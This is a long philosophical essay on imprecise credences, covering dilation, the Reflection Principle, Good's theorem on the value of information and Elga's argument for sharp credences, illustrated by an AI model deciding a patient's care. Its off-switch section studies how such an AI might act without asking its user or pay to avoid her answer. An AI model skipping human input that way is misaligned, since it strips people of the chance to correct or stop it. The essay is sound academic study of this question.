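White also had a formal objection, based on Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle. Roughly, the principle is that if you know you will rationally have a certain credence in a claim later, you should have it now. Before the toss, you know that your credence in heads will range from 0 to 1 afterwards, whichever side lands up. By Reflection, it should already range from 0 to 1. But you know the coin is fair, so it should be 0.5.

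Topey, in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, defends the objection and sets it out as five claims that cannot all be true:

1. Your credence in S is vacuous before the toss.
2. Your credence in heads is 0.5 before the toss.
3. After the toss, you have the same credence in S as in heads.
4. The toss does not change your credence in S.
5. The toss does not change your credence in heads.

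Updating a set in the standard way means giving up the fifth claim. Giving up the fourth instead is no better for a defender of vacuous credences. If seeing "S" sharpened your credence in S to 0.5, seeing "not S" would too, and Reflection would then require a credence of 0.5 from the start. Topey concludes that anyone who accepts Reflection has to give up the first claim. He allows that Reflection fails for people who expect to lose information or reason badly, but neither applies here.

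In this form, the argument works only if the range of your credence in S is symmetric around 1/2, though Topey thinks it works against any imprecision in that credence. If your credence in S ran from 0.6 to 0.8, your later credence in heads would run from 0.6 to 0.8 or from 0.2 to 0.4, depending on which side landed up, so you would have no single future credence to adopt in advance. The assistant's range, from 0.3 to 0.7, is symmetric, so the objection applies to its opinion of the rater.

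Every distribution in the set satisfies Reflection. If a distribution gives S probability p before the toss, its later probability for heads will be either p or 1 − p, each with probability 1/2, and these average to 1/2. For precise credences, this averaging is a theorem of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests thinking of the set as a committee. Its members agree about the coin before the toss and disagree about it afterwards, without any of them being unreasonable. The dispute is over whether Reflection also applies to the range as a whole.

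### The same range from different sets

James Joyce replied to White in 2010. He accepted that dilation is unavoidable for anyone who allows imprecise credences, but denied that you will end up in the same state of belief about heads however the coin lands. The range of probabilities is the same either way, but the set of distributions that produces it is different. If the rater says "comfort", every distribution gives R the same probability as V1, so a distribution that began with a probability of 0.3 for V1 now gives R a probability of 0.3. If she says "length of life", every distribution gives R the same probability as V2, so that same distribution gives R a probability of 0.7. Joyce therefore holds that there is no single future state for Reflection to apply to.

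Topey answers that people with precise credences can also reach the same credence in a claim by learning different things that leave their other beliefs different, and Reflection still applies to them. In his example, Mark can't remember who came to his party. His credence is 0.3 that Amanda was there and 0.7 for each of Becky and Carl. A friend promises to tell him tomorrow either that Amanda and Becky were both there or both absent, or that the same is true of Amanda and Carl. Topey says Mark will end up with a credence of 0.5 that Amanda was there either way, so he should adopt that credence today.

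The figure depends on how the friend chooses what to say. If the three guests' attendance was independent and she picks at random when both statements are true, Mark's credence should be about 0.43 as soon as he hears the promise, and should stay there whatever she tells him. Topey is still right that a precise credence that will have the same value whatever happens must already have that value. But this follows from the averaging theorem, which applies to one distribution at a time and doesn't determine how a range of credences should behave. The party example therefore gives only limited support to applying Reflection to sets.

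Topey also argues that your attitude to heads should not depend on which side lands up. After "S" lands up, you have the same attitude to heads as to S, and after "not S" lands up, you have the same attitude to heads as to not-S. The toss changes neither your attitude to S nor your attitude to not-S. So if your attitude to heads depended on which side landed up, your attitudes to S and not-S must have differed before the toss, even though you had no evidence for either.

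A defender of Joyce could accept the conclusion, because the two attitudes differ in a way that matters to a bettor. Two tickets that each pay 1 if S is true have a combined expected value anywhere from 0 to 2, while a ticket on S and a ticket on not-S are together worth exactly 1. With a precise credence of 0.5 in S, both pairs would have an expected value of 1. Opposite attitudes like these can rest on the same evidence, since neither favours S over not-S. But even if Joyce's reply is accepted, someone who asks you only how confident you are in heads will get the same imprecise answer whichever side landed up.

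### An account on which the coin stays at 0.5

In *The Dispositional Account of Credence*, Anna Mahtani tries to avoid dilation altogether. She starts from de Finetti's idea that your credence is the price you would name for a bet. For a fair coin, you would name 0.5 in every situation like your present one. But if you were asked about the chance that a neighbour has a tin of sardines in her cupboard, you might name 0.356 in one such situation and 0.357 in another, for no particular reason.

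On the standard account, one set of distributions represents all of these dispositions. Mahtani instead uses a separate set for each situation. Each set contains every assignment of credences that fits the prices you would name in that situation, including any that violate the laws of probability. The collection of these sets represents your state of belief. You are rational if, in each situation, at least one assignment that obeys those laws fits all your prices, even if the prices you would name in different situations do not fit together.

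After you have seen "S" land up, you might then behave as follows.

- Asked about heads, you always say 0.5.
- Asked only about S, you might name any number between 0 and 1.
- Asked about S together with heads, or together with the claim that S is true if and only if the coin landed heads, you say 0.5 for S.

You never name incoherent prices in any one situation, so Mahtani counts you as rational. Your credence in heads has not dilated, and your credence in S has not become precise. But if your credence in S ran from 0.6 to 0.8, you could not keep saying 0.5 for heads and a number in that range for S when asked about both, so at least one credence would have to change.

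This fits how people would probably bet in White's case, but it has an awkward consequence for the assistant. After hearing the first rater, the assistant could use any credence in V1 from 0.3 to 0.7 when deciding only about care. If it had to decide about care and the rater's reliability together, and stayed at 0.5 about the rater, it would have to use exactly 0.5 for V1. The precision of its view about comfort would then depend on which other questions came up at the same time. Mahtani also leaves for another paper how a rational person's dispositions should change over time, and on the standard account dilation arises during such a change.

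### A condition that turned out to be too weak

The results of Seidenfeld and Wasserman described above include necessary conditions for dilation and a sufficient one, but none that is both. Pedersen and Wheeler proposed a necessary and sufficient condition for closed, convex sets of distributions. For each answer H, every distribution that brings the probability of E given H close enough to its minimum must make E and H negatively correlated, and every distribution that brings it close enough to its maximum must make them positively correlated.

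In *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, Nielsen and Stewart (2021) show that Pedersen and Wheeler's condition is necessary for dilation but not sufficient. Their example uses two distributions and every weighted average of them. The credence in a certain claim initially ranges from 0.25 to 0.625. One answer widens this range to about 0.06 to 0.92, and the other changes it to about 0.27 to 0.83. Because the second answer raises the lower end, there is no dilation, even though all the correlations are as the condition requires.

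The problem arises because correlation depends on how the answer changes each distribution's own probability for E, whereas dilation depends on how the new probabilities compare with the lowest and highest initial probabilities in the whole set. In White's puzzle, every distribution starts by giving heads a probability of 0.5, so the two comparisons are equivalent. The same is true of the rater's reliability. The counterexample therefore corrects the general theory without affecting the cases that philosophers have argued about. Wasserman and Seidenfeld had already published an exact condition in 1994 for simple models in which an enquiry has two possible answers.

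### When the whole set spreads out

Dilation concerns a single claim, whereas Stewart and Nielsen, in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, ask how far apart the distributions in a set are overall. They measure the distance between two distributions by the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one claim. The spread of a set is the largest distance between any two of its members, or the least upper bound of these distances if there is no largest. An enquiry *distends* a set if every possible answer increases its spread.

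The rater example shows that dilation can occur without distention. Before the rater answers, the largest disagreement in the assistant's set is 0.4, over V1. If r is 0.5, it is still 0.4 after either answer. If r is 0.8, it falls to about 0.27, so the members of the set have moved closer together overall, even though they used to agree about the rater and now don't.

Distention can also occur without dilation. In an example with Stewart and Nielsen's numbers, two doctors divide their probability among four possible diagnoses.

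| Diagnosis | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The doctors' largest disagreement about any claim is 0.1. A test then reveals whether the diagnosis is among the first two or the last two. If it is among the first two, the first doctor gives diagnosis 2 a probability of 2/3 and the second gives it 1/2, a difference of about 0.17. If it is among the last two, they give diagnosis 4 probabilities of 6/7 and 3/4, a difference of about 0.11. Their largest disagreement grows either way, but neither this test nor any other enquiry into these four possibilities dilates any claim.

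Seidenfeld and his co-authors presented dilation as a contrast to the theorems showing that differences between priors "wash out". Stewart and Nielsen point out that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, who proved the best known of these theorems in 1962, measured agreement by the overall distance. Dilation does not imply a short-run increase in that distance, which would be distention. Dilation at one stage is also compatible with agreement later. If two more independent 80% raters say "comfort" after the first, the assistant's credence that the first was reliable narrows from 0.63–0.90 to about 0.96–0.99.

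*Divisive conditioning* (1997), by Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman, shows that in some statistical models that use sets of priors, dilation still occurs even as the amount of data grows without limit.

### Imprecision that spreads and stays

The dependence between the claims explains why each distribution moves, and Joyce's distinction between a range and a set weakens the argument from Reflection. But the assistant can still foresee that an answer will make its credence less precise without removing any of its evidence, and this is harder to explain away. People who favour sets often say that a narrow range represents a lot of evidence and a wide range little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that dilation is a counterexample. After hearing the rater's answer, the assistant has strictly more evidence but a wider range of credences in her reliability, so the width of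 a range cannot in general measure the amount of evidence behind it.

The Encyclopedia also suggests that the initial precision might be the odd part. This is hard to accept in White's case, because someone who knows that a coin is fair should have a credence of 0.5 in heads.

With a coin, you can recover the lost precision by scraping off the paint and looking. You can't do anything similar when evidence cannot settle the value question. Once the rater has said "comfort", she is reliable exactly if V1 is true, so any evidence about her reliability on this question would also be evidence about V1. If no evidence can change the ratio of V1 to V2, none can narrow the assistant's credence in her reliability either. Asking more people would only create more imprecise credences. After ten independent raters, each as likely to be wrong as right, the assistant would have a credence of 0.3 to 0.7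 in the reliability of each, and its credence that comfort is what matters would still run from 0.3 to 0.7.

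## Whether an imprecise agent wants to learn

An assistant may prefer not to hear an answer if it knows the answer will make its credence less precise. I. J. Good proved that an agent with precise credences never has this reason to avoid free evidence, but one step of his proof fails when the agent's credences are represented by a set of distributions.

### Good's theorem

Suppose someone has to pick from a fixed list of options, and can either pick now or first learn the answer to some question at no cost. Good's theorem says that if they have precise credences and maximise expected value, learning first is worth at least as much as picking now. The proof has four steps.

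1. Let X be the option with the highest expected value now.
2. After any answer, the agent will pick whatever is best on its updated credences, and on those credences its pick is at least as good as X.
3. Multiplying the value of each later pick by the probability of the answer that leads to it, and adding the results, gives the value of learning first. This is at least as high as the average of X's later expected values, weighted in the same way.
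4. By the laws of probability, that average is X's expected value now.

For example, an assistant with a credence of 0.5 in V1 (that comfort is what matters) values home care and the hospital at 5 each. If it first consults the rater who is right 80% of the time and follows her answer, its expected value rises to 8. If its credence in V1 were 0.9, it would choose home care whatever she said, so consulting her would neither raise nor lower its expected value.

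*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists the theorem's conditions. Learning must be free, and choosing an option must not affect how probable the states of the world are. The agent must have an ordinary probability distribution, which sums to 1 even over infinitely many possibilities, and must expect to update and choose as the theory requires. Other people's reactions can also make acquiring information harmful, as Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971.

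Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld examined the limits of the theorem in 2008. London and Mohseni report that the three found that it can fail for some unusual priors, such as those that do not sum to 1, and for imprecise credences.

### A bet on the rater

The rater discussed earlier is as likely to be wrong as right, and any answer she gives dilates the assistant's credence in her reliability.

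Suppose the assistant can take a bet that pays 1 if she is reliable and loses 0.8 if she isn't. Some real decisions have the same structure, such as whether to let her advise another family on the same question. If q is the credence that she is reliable, the bet's expected value is q − 0.8(1 − q), or 1.8q − 0.8.

| Stage | Credence that she is reliable | Expected value of the bet | Choice under Γ-maximin |
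|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.5 | 0.1 | Bet |
| After "comfort" | 0.3 to 0.7 | −0.26 to 0.46 | Refuse |
| After "length of life" | 0.3 to 0.7 | −0.26 to 0.46 | Refuse |

Refusing is worth 0. An assistant that follows Γ-maximin can therefore bet now, which is worth 0.1, or hear the answer, refuse the bet and get 0. If it foresees this, it will sacrifice up to 0.1 to avoid hearing the answer.

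Good's proof fails at step 4. The bet's lower expectation is 0.1 now and −0.26 after either answer, so the later figures do not average to the present one. The −0.26 comes from the distribution that began with V1 at 0.3 if the answer is "comfort", and from the one that began with V1 at 0.7 if the answer is "length of life". No distribution in the set gives the bet a value of −0.26 after both answers.

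Good's theorem still holds for each distribution separately. Someone with a precise credence of 0.7 in V1 would bet after hearing "comfort", when the bet is worth 0.46, and refuse after hearing "length of life". Each answer has a probability of 1/2, so learning first is worth 0.23, compared with 0.1 for betting now. Someone with a credence of 0.5 would bet either way, so they would not mind hearing the answer. If we think of the set as a committee, every member would listen for free and some would pay to listen, yet the committee as a whole pays to avoid listening. This is because each member calculates as if they will make the later choice alone, but the committee will make it by a cautious rule.

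The problem arises only if the assistant has to hear the answer before it chooses. If it could place the bet first and hear the answer afterward, it would lose nothing.

### Rules that permit either choice

When there are only two options, maximality and E-admissibility permit the same ones. Before the assistant hears the answer, both rules require it to bet. Afterwards, both permit it to bet or refuse. The value of listening therefore depends on what the assistant expects to do. It loses nothing by listening if it is sure it will still bet, and loses 0.1 if it is sure it will refuse.

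*Trust the Evidence* (Molinari 2023) discusses a way of applying maximality when the later choice is open, by comparing whole menus of options. One menu excludes another if two conditions hold on every distribution in the set: some option in the first menu must beat each option in the second, and each option in the first must beat some option in the second. Suppose the assistant could pay 0.05 to bet without listening, for a net value of 0.05. If it listens, its menu contains the bet, worth 0.1 by its present credences, and refusing, worth 0. Refusing does not beat 0.05, so the second condition fails. The listening menu therefore does not exclude paying, and the assistant may pay. It may also listen, because the menu it gets by paying does not exclude the listening menu. Molinari reports that researchers have extended the rules for imprecise credences to sequences of choices in several ways,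 all of which sometimes permit paying to avoid free evidence.

In 2016, Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele recovered part of Good's result. As Molinari describes it, they showed that under a version of maximality for sequences of choices, accepting free evidence is always permissible, though not always required. For any distribution in the set, maximality permits choosing, after each answer, the option that is best on that distribution once it is updated. By Good's theorem, learning and then picking those options is worth at least as much on that distribution as picking now. So picking now cannot be better on every distribution than this permissible way of using the evidence.

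This differs from Γ-maximin, which can require the assistant to pay. But the assistant still has to make the later choice, and the problem returns if it chooses cautiously. Levi's second-stage test of security would select refusal after either answer, so an assistant that foresaw this would again have a reason to pay.

Less cautious rules avoid the loss in this example. An agent who minimizes maximum regret takes the bet after either answer, because the maximum regret is 0.26 for betting and 0.46 for refusing. An agent who uses a weighted average of the lower and upper expectations also takes it, unless the lower expectation gets more than about 64% of the weight.

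### Committing to a plan

A Γ-maximin assistant could also avoid the loss by deciding in advance how it will respond to each answer. It can use its present credences to choose among the four possible plans.

| Plan | Expected value across the set |
|---|---|
| Bet after either answer | 0.1 |
| Bet only after "comfort" | −0.13 to 0.23 |
| Bet only after "length of life" | −0.13 to 0.23 |
| Never bet | 0 |

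The first plan has the highest lower expectation, and it is worth as much as betting now. In *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, Iskandar (2026) proves the general result that, under Γ-maximin, free information never has negative value if the agent can commit to any plan, including plans that make the same choice whatever the answer. If these fixed-choice plans are unavailable, the value can be negative.

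Iskandar says that in decisions about which medical research to fund, the analyst is always free not to act on inconclusive evidence, so the condition holds. But an agent that is free to ignore an answer may not want to ignore it once it arrives. The assistant is free to bet after the rater has spoken, but Γ-maximin then requires it to refuse. It needs a way to hold itself to the plan, as it did when it considered tossing a coin to decide the patient's care.

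Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, likewise argue that people who represent their uncertainty by a set of distributions are sometimes better off ignoring information, even when it is relevant, and that ignoring it avoids dilation. But ignoring all information would be a mistake. With the 80% rater, the best plan is to provide home care if she says "comfort" and the hospital if she says "length of life". This plan is worth 8 under every distribution, while the mixture of care, the assistant's best option without her, is worth 4.

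Γ-maximin also does not make people undervalue information in general. Iskandar shows that perfect information never has negative value under the rule, and can be worth more than it would be to anyone with a precise credence from the set. In the care example, an infallible rater would let the assistant score 10 whichever hypothesis is true, a gain of 6 over the mixture. For someone with a precise credence between 0.3 and 0.7, the gain would be between 3 and 5, because home care or the hospital is already worth at least 5 to that person. If the assistant could toss a fair coin to choose between home care and the hospital, its gain from the rater would fall to 5.

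Iskandar also applies the method to a model of treatment for chemotherapy side effects, using a set of distributions built from 12 combinations of evidence. Perfect information is worth between £84 and £514 per patient, depending on the distribution, and £189 under Γ-maximin. But when evidence cannot settle value uncertainty, perfect information about V1 and V2 is unavailable. The available answers are like the 50% rater's, which the Γ-maximin assistant would accept some loss to avoid.

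### Trusting a better-informed self

One way to value evidence is to refuse to pay to avoid it. Another, which Molinari suggests, is to treat your better-informed self as an expert. Agents with precise credences value evidence in both ways. The difficulty for imprecise agents was that Reflection, the usual principle of deference, conflicts with dilation when it applies to ranges of credences.

Molinari replaces it with *Strong Total Trust*. A gamble is desirable to an agent if its expected value is positive on every distribution in the agent's set. You defer to an expert if, on learning that the expert finds a gamble desirable, you would find it desirable too. Molinari proves that imprecise agents always defer to their updated selves, provided that every distribution gives each possibility some probability. If a gamble is desirable after each of several answers, then on every distribution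 its expected value given that one of those answers occurs is a weighted average of positive numbers, and so is positive.

We can also state the principle using a sealed envelope. Suppose it contains an instruction to choose the hospital if the assistant would definitely prefer the hospital after hearing the 80% rater, and to choose home care otherwise. Following the instruction is worth 8 on every distribution, while home care alone is worth between 3 and 7, so the assistant should prefer the envelope.

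In the bet on the 50% rater, however, the informed assistant has no definite preference between betting and refusing. An envelope filled in by the rule "refuse if you would definitely prefer to, and otherwise bet" therefore always contains "bet". The assistant can satisfy the principle completely and still pay 0.1 not to hear the answer. Molinari accepts that this kind of deference is weaker than never paying to avoid evidence. Such deference answers the objection that dilation makes people distrust their future judgments, but the loss in the bet arises when the future self has no definite judgment to trust.

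The principle also covers only choices between two options. As the better mixture (F) showed, E-admissibility can depend on features of a set that pairwise comparisons miss. Molinari leaves open whether a similar principle could cover larger menus.

### Clarifying values instead of gathering evidence

When evidence cannot help, an agent might still gain by describing its options more carefully. London and Mohseni prove a counterpart of Good's theorem for more careful descriptions. In their example, an arborist and a baker both want the same rare orange, then realise that one wants the seeds and the other the rind. They can then divide the orange in a way that suits them both.

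Suppose home care for one person is worth 5, and reflection would reveal two ways of arranging it, one worth 7 and the other 3. The assistant doesn't yet know which is which, but it expects to be able to choose the better one. The theorem assumes that an option's present value equals its expected value after reflection, and that the agent thinks the newly distinguished versions of the option might differ in value. Under these and other broad conditions, reflection has strictly positive expected value.

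London and Mohseni say their results also apply within Levi's framework for unresolved values. Such reflection can help the assistant find an arrangement that does well on both V1 and V2, even if it doesn't settle which is true.

### The off-switch game

Some AI researchers have used reasoning like Good's to argue that a machine unsure of people's preferences will let them overrule it. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, a robot does not know the value U that an action would have for a person. It can act, do nothing, or propose the action and let the person decide. Doing nothing is worth 0. If the person approves exactly when U is at least 0, deferring is worth U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. The expected value of deferring is therefore never lower than that of acting or doing nothing, and it is higher than both if the robot thinks U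 could be either positive or negative.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) illustrates this with an example from Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. He thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking has an expected value of 10. If he asks first, there is a 60% chance that she will approve, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

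Neth argues that the guarantee fails for imprecise credences, because machines that use them sometimes prefer not to learn. Developers may want such machines when there is too little information for exact probabilities. If Rob is one of them, he might have no incentive to find out what Alice wants. Neth bases this on general results about imprecise credences and does not work through an example.

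The argument also requires that Alice's answer might be wrong. If she always answers correctly, deferring is at least as good as booking or doing nothing at every value of U, so no set of probabilities can make it worse. For example, suppose Rob's set contains the distribution above and another on which the hotel's value runs from −60 to 40. Booking is worth 10 on the first and −10 on the second, while deferring is worth 18 and 8, so Rob defers under Γ-maximin. Under maximality, imprecision makes a small difference if the set also includes a distribution on which Alice is certain to like the hotel. Booking and deferring tie on that distribution, so Rob may book without asking.

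The difference can be larger when answers are fallible. Suppose an action will gain 1 or lose 0.8, Rob's credence that it will gain is exactly 0.5, and the chance that Alice judges it correctly is somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9. Under Γ-maximin, Rob would act if she said yes and refrain if she said no. By his current credences, asking is worth between 0.05 and 0.41, while acting immediately is worth 0.1. Because the worst case for asking is below 0.1, he would act without asking, and would give up as much as 0.05 to avoid her answer. If he had a precise credence of 0.7 that she would judge correctly, he would value asking at 0.23 and ask.

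Committing to a plan does not solve this problem. Rob could agree to listen on condition that he acts whatever Alice says, which is worth 0.1. He would no longer mind hearing her answer, but she could no longer stop him. Neth makes the similar point that "deferring" might then mean learning what Alice prefers and ignoring it.

Neth gives three other reasons to doubt the guarantee, all of which apply even if Rob's credences are precise. Rob might follow a theory that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and so avoid evidence because it could mislead him. He might be unsure that he will update correctly, since exact Bayesian updating is often too hard to compute. Finally, Alice's answers might be misleading. If Rob thinks the hotel's value is between −10 and 90, booking is worth 40 and asking an infallible Alice is worth 40.5. If she has about a 1.2% chance of error, that is enough to make booking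 the better choice. Good's theorem still holds, so Rob would be willing to listen to her. He refuses to defer because he would also give up the option to overrule her.

One response is to build only machines that maximise expected value with precise credences. Neth replies that many people care about ambiguity and may want machines that reflect this. Bradley and Steele's result suggests a compromise, since a machine that follows maximality could also be given a rule to accept free evidence whenever this is permissible. It would then always accept free evidence, though it might still not follow instructions.

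Precise credences would not give the assistant a reason to consult anyone about unresolvable value uncertainty either. The off-switch theorem assumes that the person's decision reveals what is good for her. If no available evidence distinguishes V1 from V2, nobody's answer can reveal that. An assistant with a credence of 0.7 in V1 would choose home care both before and after hearing the 50% rater's answer, so the answer would have no value for that decision.

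## Two objections from conduct: forgone gains and too many permitted options

Using a set of distributions can leave the assistant worse off even when it has nothing to learn. Critics object that someone who uses a set may turn down a gain they would get whichever hypothesis is true, and that a wide set permits them to do almost anything.

### Two offers that are good together

Suppose a doctor offers two treatments for the patient, one after the other, and the assistant must accept or refuse each. A drug would lengthen her life but make her less comfortable. A strong painkiller would make her more comfortable but shorten her life. Neither changes how well the other works, so the score for accepting both is the sum of their separate scores.

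| Treatments accepted | Score under V1 (comfort) | Score under V2 (length of life) | Value at p = 0.3 | Value at p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug only | −10 | 15 | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| Painkiller only | 15 | −10 | −2.5 | 7.5 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The drug alone is worth 15 − 25p, which is positive when p is below 0.6, and the painkiller alone is worth 25p − 10, which is positive when p is above 0.4. If the assistant's credence in V1 runs from 0.3 to 0.7, maximality and E-admissibility permit it to refuse each treatment as the doctor offers it. The assistant may therefore refuse both and score 0, although accepting both would have scored 5 whichever hypothesis is true. An assistant with a precise credence never refuses both, because every value of p is below 0.6 or above 0.4.

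The loss does not depend on putting V1 and V2 on a common scale. If all of V2's scores were ten times as large, both treatments together would still score higher than no treatment on each hypothesis.

### Elga's argument for precise credences

The figures come from Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, where they are winnings and losses in dollars. Bet A loses $10 if some claim H is true and wins $15 otherwise, and Bet B does the reverse. The person's credence in H runs from 10% to 80%. She cares only about money, values every dollar equally, knows that both bets are coming, and will not change her opinion of H between them. Elga's argument has five premises:

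1. Anyone who thinks that rational people can have imprecise credences must explain how those credences limit what such people may choose.
2. A rational person in this situation accepts at least one of the bets.
3. Rules that judge each bet separately, and permit either answer, allow her to refuse both.
4. Rules that turn her range into one exact number prevent this, but they remove the reason for having a range.
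5. Rules that tie her answer on Bet B to her answer on Bet A impose different requirements in situations that are alike in every way she cares about.

Elga concludes that perfect rationality requires precise credences. He leaves open whether two people with the same evidence may have different ones.

Elga's example for the fourth premise is the midpoint rule, which treats a range of 10% to 80% as a credence of 45%. A ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $45. Elga thinks that evidence too thin to justify an exact credence is also too thin to justify an exact price.

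The midpoint rule has a further fault. Someone who follows it may not bet like any rational person with precise credences, as Sarah Moss pointed out and Elga (2012) acknowledges in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. Suppose the assistant is sure only that exactly one of three value hypotheses is true and that none has a probability above 0.5. Each probability then runs from 0 to 0.5, so the rule values a ticket that pays 1 if a given hypothesis is true at 0.25. It values the three tickets at 0.75 in total, although together they are certain to pay 1.

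One of the proposals covered by the fifth premise is that refusing Bet A narrows the person's credence in H to between 60% and 80%, so she then accepts Bet B. Elga objects that her own choice is not evidence about H. Someone unsure whether it will rain might reasonably put on either a poncho or a suede jacket, but putting on the poncho should not make them confident of rain. Similarly, refusing the drug should not make the assistant more confident that comfort is what matters.

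Another proposal is that a person who refuses Bet A should at the same time plan to accept Bet B, and then keep to the plan. Elga compares a situation in which Sally has refused Bet A and now faces Bet B with one in which she has only ever faced Bet B. Her credence in H and the money she could win or lose from here on are the same in both. Since money is all she cares about, rationality can't require her to accept Bet B in one situation and leave her free to refuse it in the other. It would be different if breaking a plan upset her, but the example rules that out. Elga thinks a bare rule against breaking plans then has no more to recommend it than a rule against breaking mirrors.

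He makes the same objection to the proposal that the two refusals are irrational together, though neither is irrational alone. Defenders of "resolute choice", such as David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, reject the objection. They argue that following a plan can be rational even when it no longer serves one's present desires, because people who keep their plans do better overall.

Elga supports the second premise only by asking readers to imagine someone who refuses both bets, and admits he has no further argument for it. Levi had already considered a similar case and accepted that a rational person could refuse both, because nobody has to use the same distribution for two separate choices. Seidenfeld wrote that he was sure "cowards may be rational" in response to the suggestion that only a coward would turn down both sides of a bet.

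### A cautious assistant that looks ahead

Elga first counted Γ-maximin among the rules that allow a person to refuse both bets. He withdrew the claim in his errata, after Seidenfeld, and later Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, showed it was wrong. In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler gives a proof that works backwards from the second choice.

If the assistant has accepted the drug, adding the painkiller guarantees 5, while refusing it leaves a lower expectation of −2.5, so Γ-maximin requires it to accept. If it has refused the drug, the painkiller has a lower expectation of −2.5 and refusing is worth 0, so it will refuse that too. An assistant that foresees this is in effect choosing between 5 and 0 when the doctor offers the drug, so it accepts the drug and then the painkiller. The proof assumes that the assistant knows its own credences, expects them to stay the same,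 will remember its first choice, and is certain that it will follow the rule.

Chandler also proves that foresight is not enough under maximality or E-admissibility. Suppose the assistant thinks it is equally likely to accept or refuse the painkiller, whatever it does about the drug. At p = 0.7, accepting the drug is worth 1.25 and refusing it 3.75, so both rules permit refusing the drug. When the painkiller is offered, refusing it is best at p = 0.3, so both rules permit that too.

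These rules allow the assistant to end up with neither treatment, even though accepting both is better than accepting neither on every distribution. As Chandler points out, the assistant never faces a choice between "both" and "neither". When it decides about the drug, it can't yet settle what it will do about the painkiller, and once it has refused the drug, it can no longer accept both.

Γ-maximin passes Elga's test but fails a similar one, which works like the earlier coin toss between home care and the hospital. Suppose that next week only one of those two will be available, with equal chances, and that the mixture of care (C) will be available either way. Taking whichever of the two is available is worth 5, but when the time comes a Γ-maximin assistant will choose C and get only 4. No precise credence would lead it to choose C in both cases. The assistant can foresee the loss but can't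 avoid it unless it can commit to a choice in advance. Seidenfeld objects to the rule because of this incoherence in planning. Elga replies to the corrected result that Γ-maximin sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

### Choosing on a whim

Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, objects to every reply that relies on people predicting their own choices. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains in London at midday on a distant date. Someone whose credence in rain runs from 0.1 to 0.8 will reliably buy it at 5 cents and refuse it at 90 cents. At 45 cents they waver, decide on a whim, and could easily have decided the other way. Mahtani compares this to guessing whether a jar contains at least 150 sweets. If such instability is typical of imprecise credences, people can't predict what they will do about Bet B, so they can't reason backwards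 from that choice.

Mahtani therefore sets a harder test, that a good rule should allow for unstable choices when credences are imprecise but still classify refusing both bets as irrational. Of the rules on Elga's list, only those that appeal to plans or to whole sequences could pass, and their defenders would still have to answer the example of Sally.

Precise credences don't easily explain why no sensible person would refuse both bets either. If someone can have precise credences and still choose on a whim, then having them doesn't explain it. If not, then almost everyone is irrational much of the time, and irrational in the everyday sense of foolish, because that is the sense in which refusing both bets is irrational.

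Mahtani's criticism has less force against software, because developers could make an artificial assistant follow Γ-maximin exactly and give it an accurate description of its own rule. She also allows that someone might settle every open choice by a fixed habit, such as always accepting, and so behave predictably.

### Accepting one treatment to be safe

An assistant that can't predict its later choice may still be able to protect itself. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, starts by observing that Sally's case only rules out looking back, so a person considering Bet A can still think about Bet B.

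Sud calls a sequence of choices admissible if it is best on at least one distribution in the set. "Drug only", "painkiller only" and "both" are admissible, and "neither" is not. If the assistant refuses the drug, it may then refuse the painkiller too, which would be inadmissible. If it accepts the drug, its sequence will be admissible whatever it does next. Under Sud's rule, a person should avoid an option that risks an inadmissible sequence when another option does not. The assistant must therefore accept the drug, and is then free to accept or refuse the painkiller.

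This rule satisfies all of Elga's requirements. It forbids refusing both treatments, does not depend on past choices, and lets the assistant accept or refuse when there is only one offer. It also seems to pass Mahtani's test, since the assistant accepts the drug because it can't be sure what it will do later. Oddly, the order of the offers matters, so if the doctor had offered the painkiller first, the assistant would have had to accept that instead.

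Sud proves that the rule always works for a series of two-way choices between bets on a single claim, but shows that the strategy can fail when each choice has three options. In his game-show example, a contestant with a vacuous credence in a claim q opens one of doors 1 to 3 and then one of doors 4 to 6.

| Door | Payoff if q is true | Payoff if q is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 |
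| 3 | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | −4 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 |

Doors 4, 5 and 6 are each best on some distribution, so the contestant may later open any of them. Whichever door the contestant opens first, the second choice can lead to a total that is worse either way than another pair of doors would have paid. Doors 1 and 5 pay 5 or 9, while doors 2 and 6 pay 7 or 12. Doors 2 and 4 pay 9 or 6, while doors 3 and 6 pay 10 or 9. Doors 3 and 5 pay 4 or 11, which is also worse than doors 2 and 6.

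### Permission, and changes of mind

Another defence is that the rules permit the assistant to refuse both treatments but don't require it to. It can pick any distribution in its set and use it for both choices, in which case it will accept at least one treatment. Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions are too strong, and that someone with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices without satisfying them. Their argument answers the claim that imprecise credences force people into bad sequences, but not Elga's complaint that a permissive rule allows a person to knowingly give up $5.

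Moss argues that a person who refuses both bets is sometimes not at fault. She compares imprecise credences to moral dilemmas, in which a person may act on one side of the conflict and later, after a real change of heart, on the other. As Mahtani describes the view, refusing both bets seems reasonable when a person has genuinely changed her mind between them. Signs of such a change include a long interval and some mental effort. Mahtani accepts the point but replies that Elga's bets come in quick succession and concern something hardly worth agonising over.

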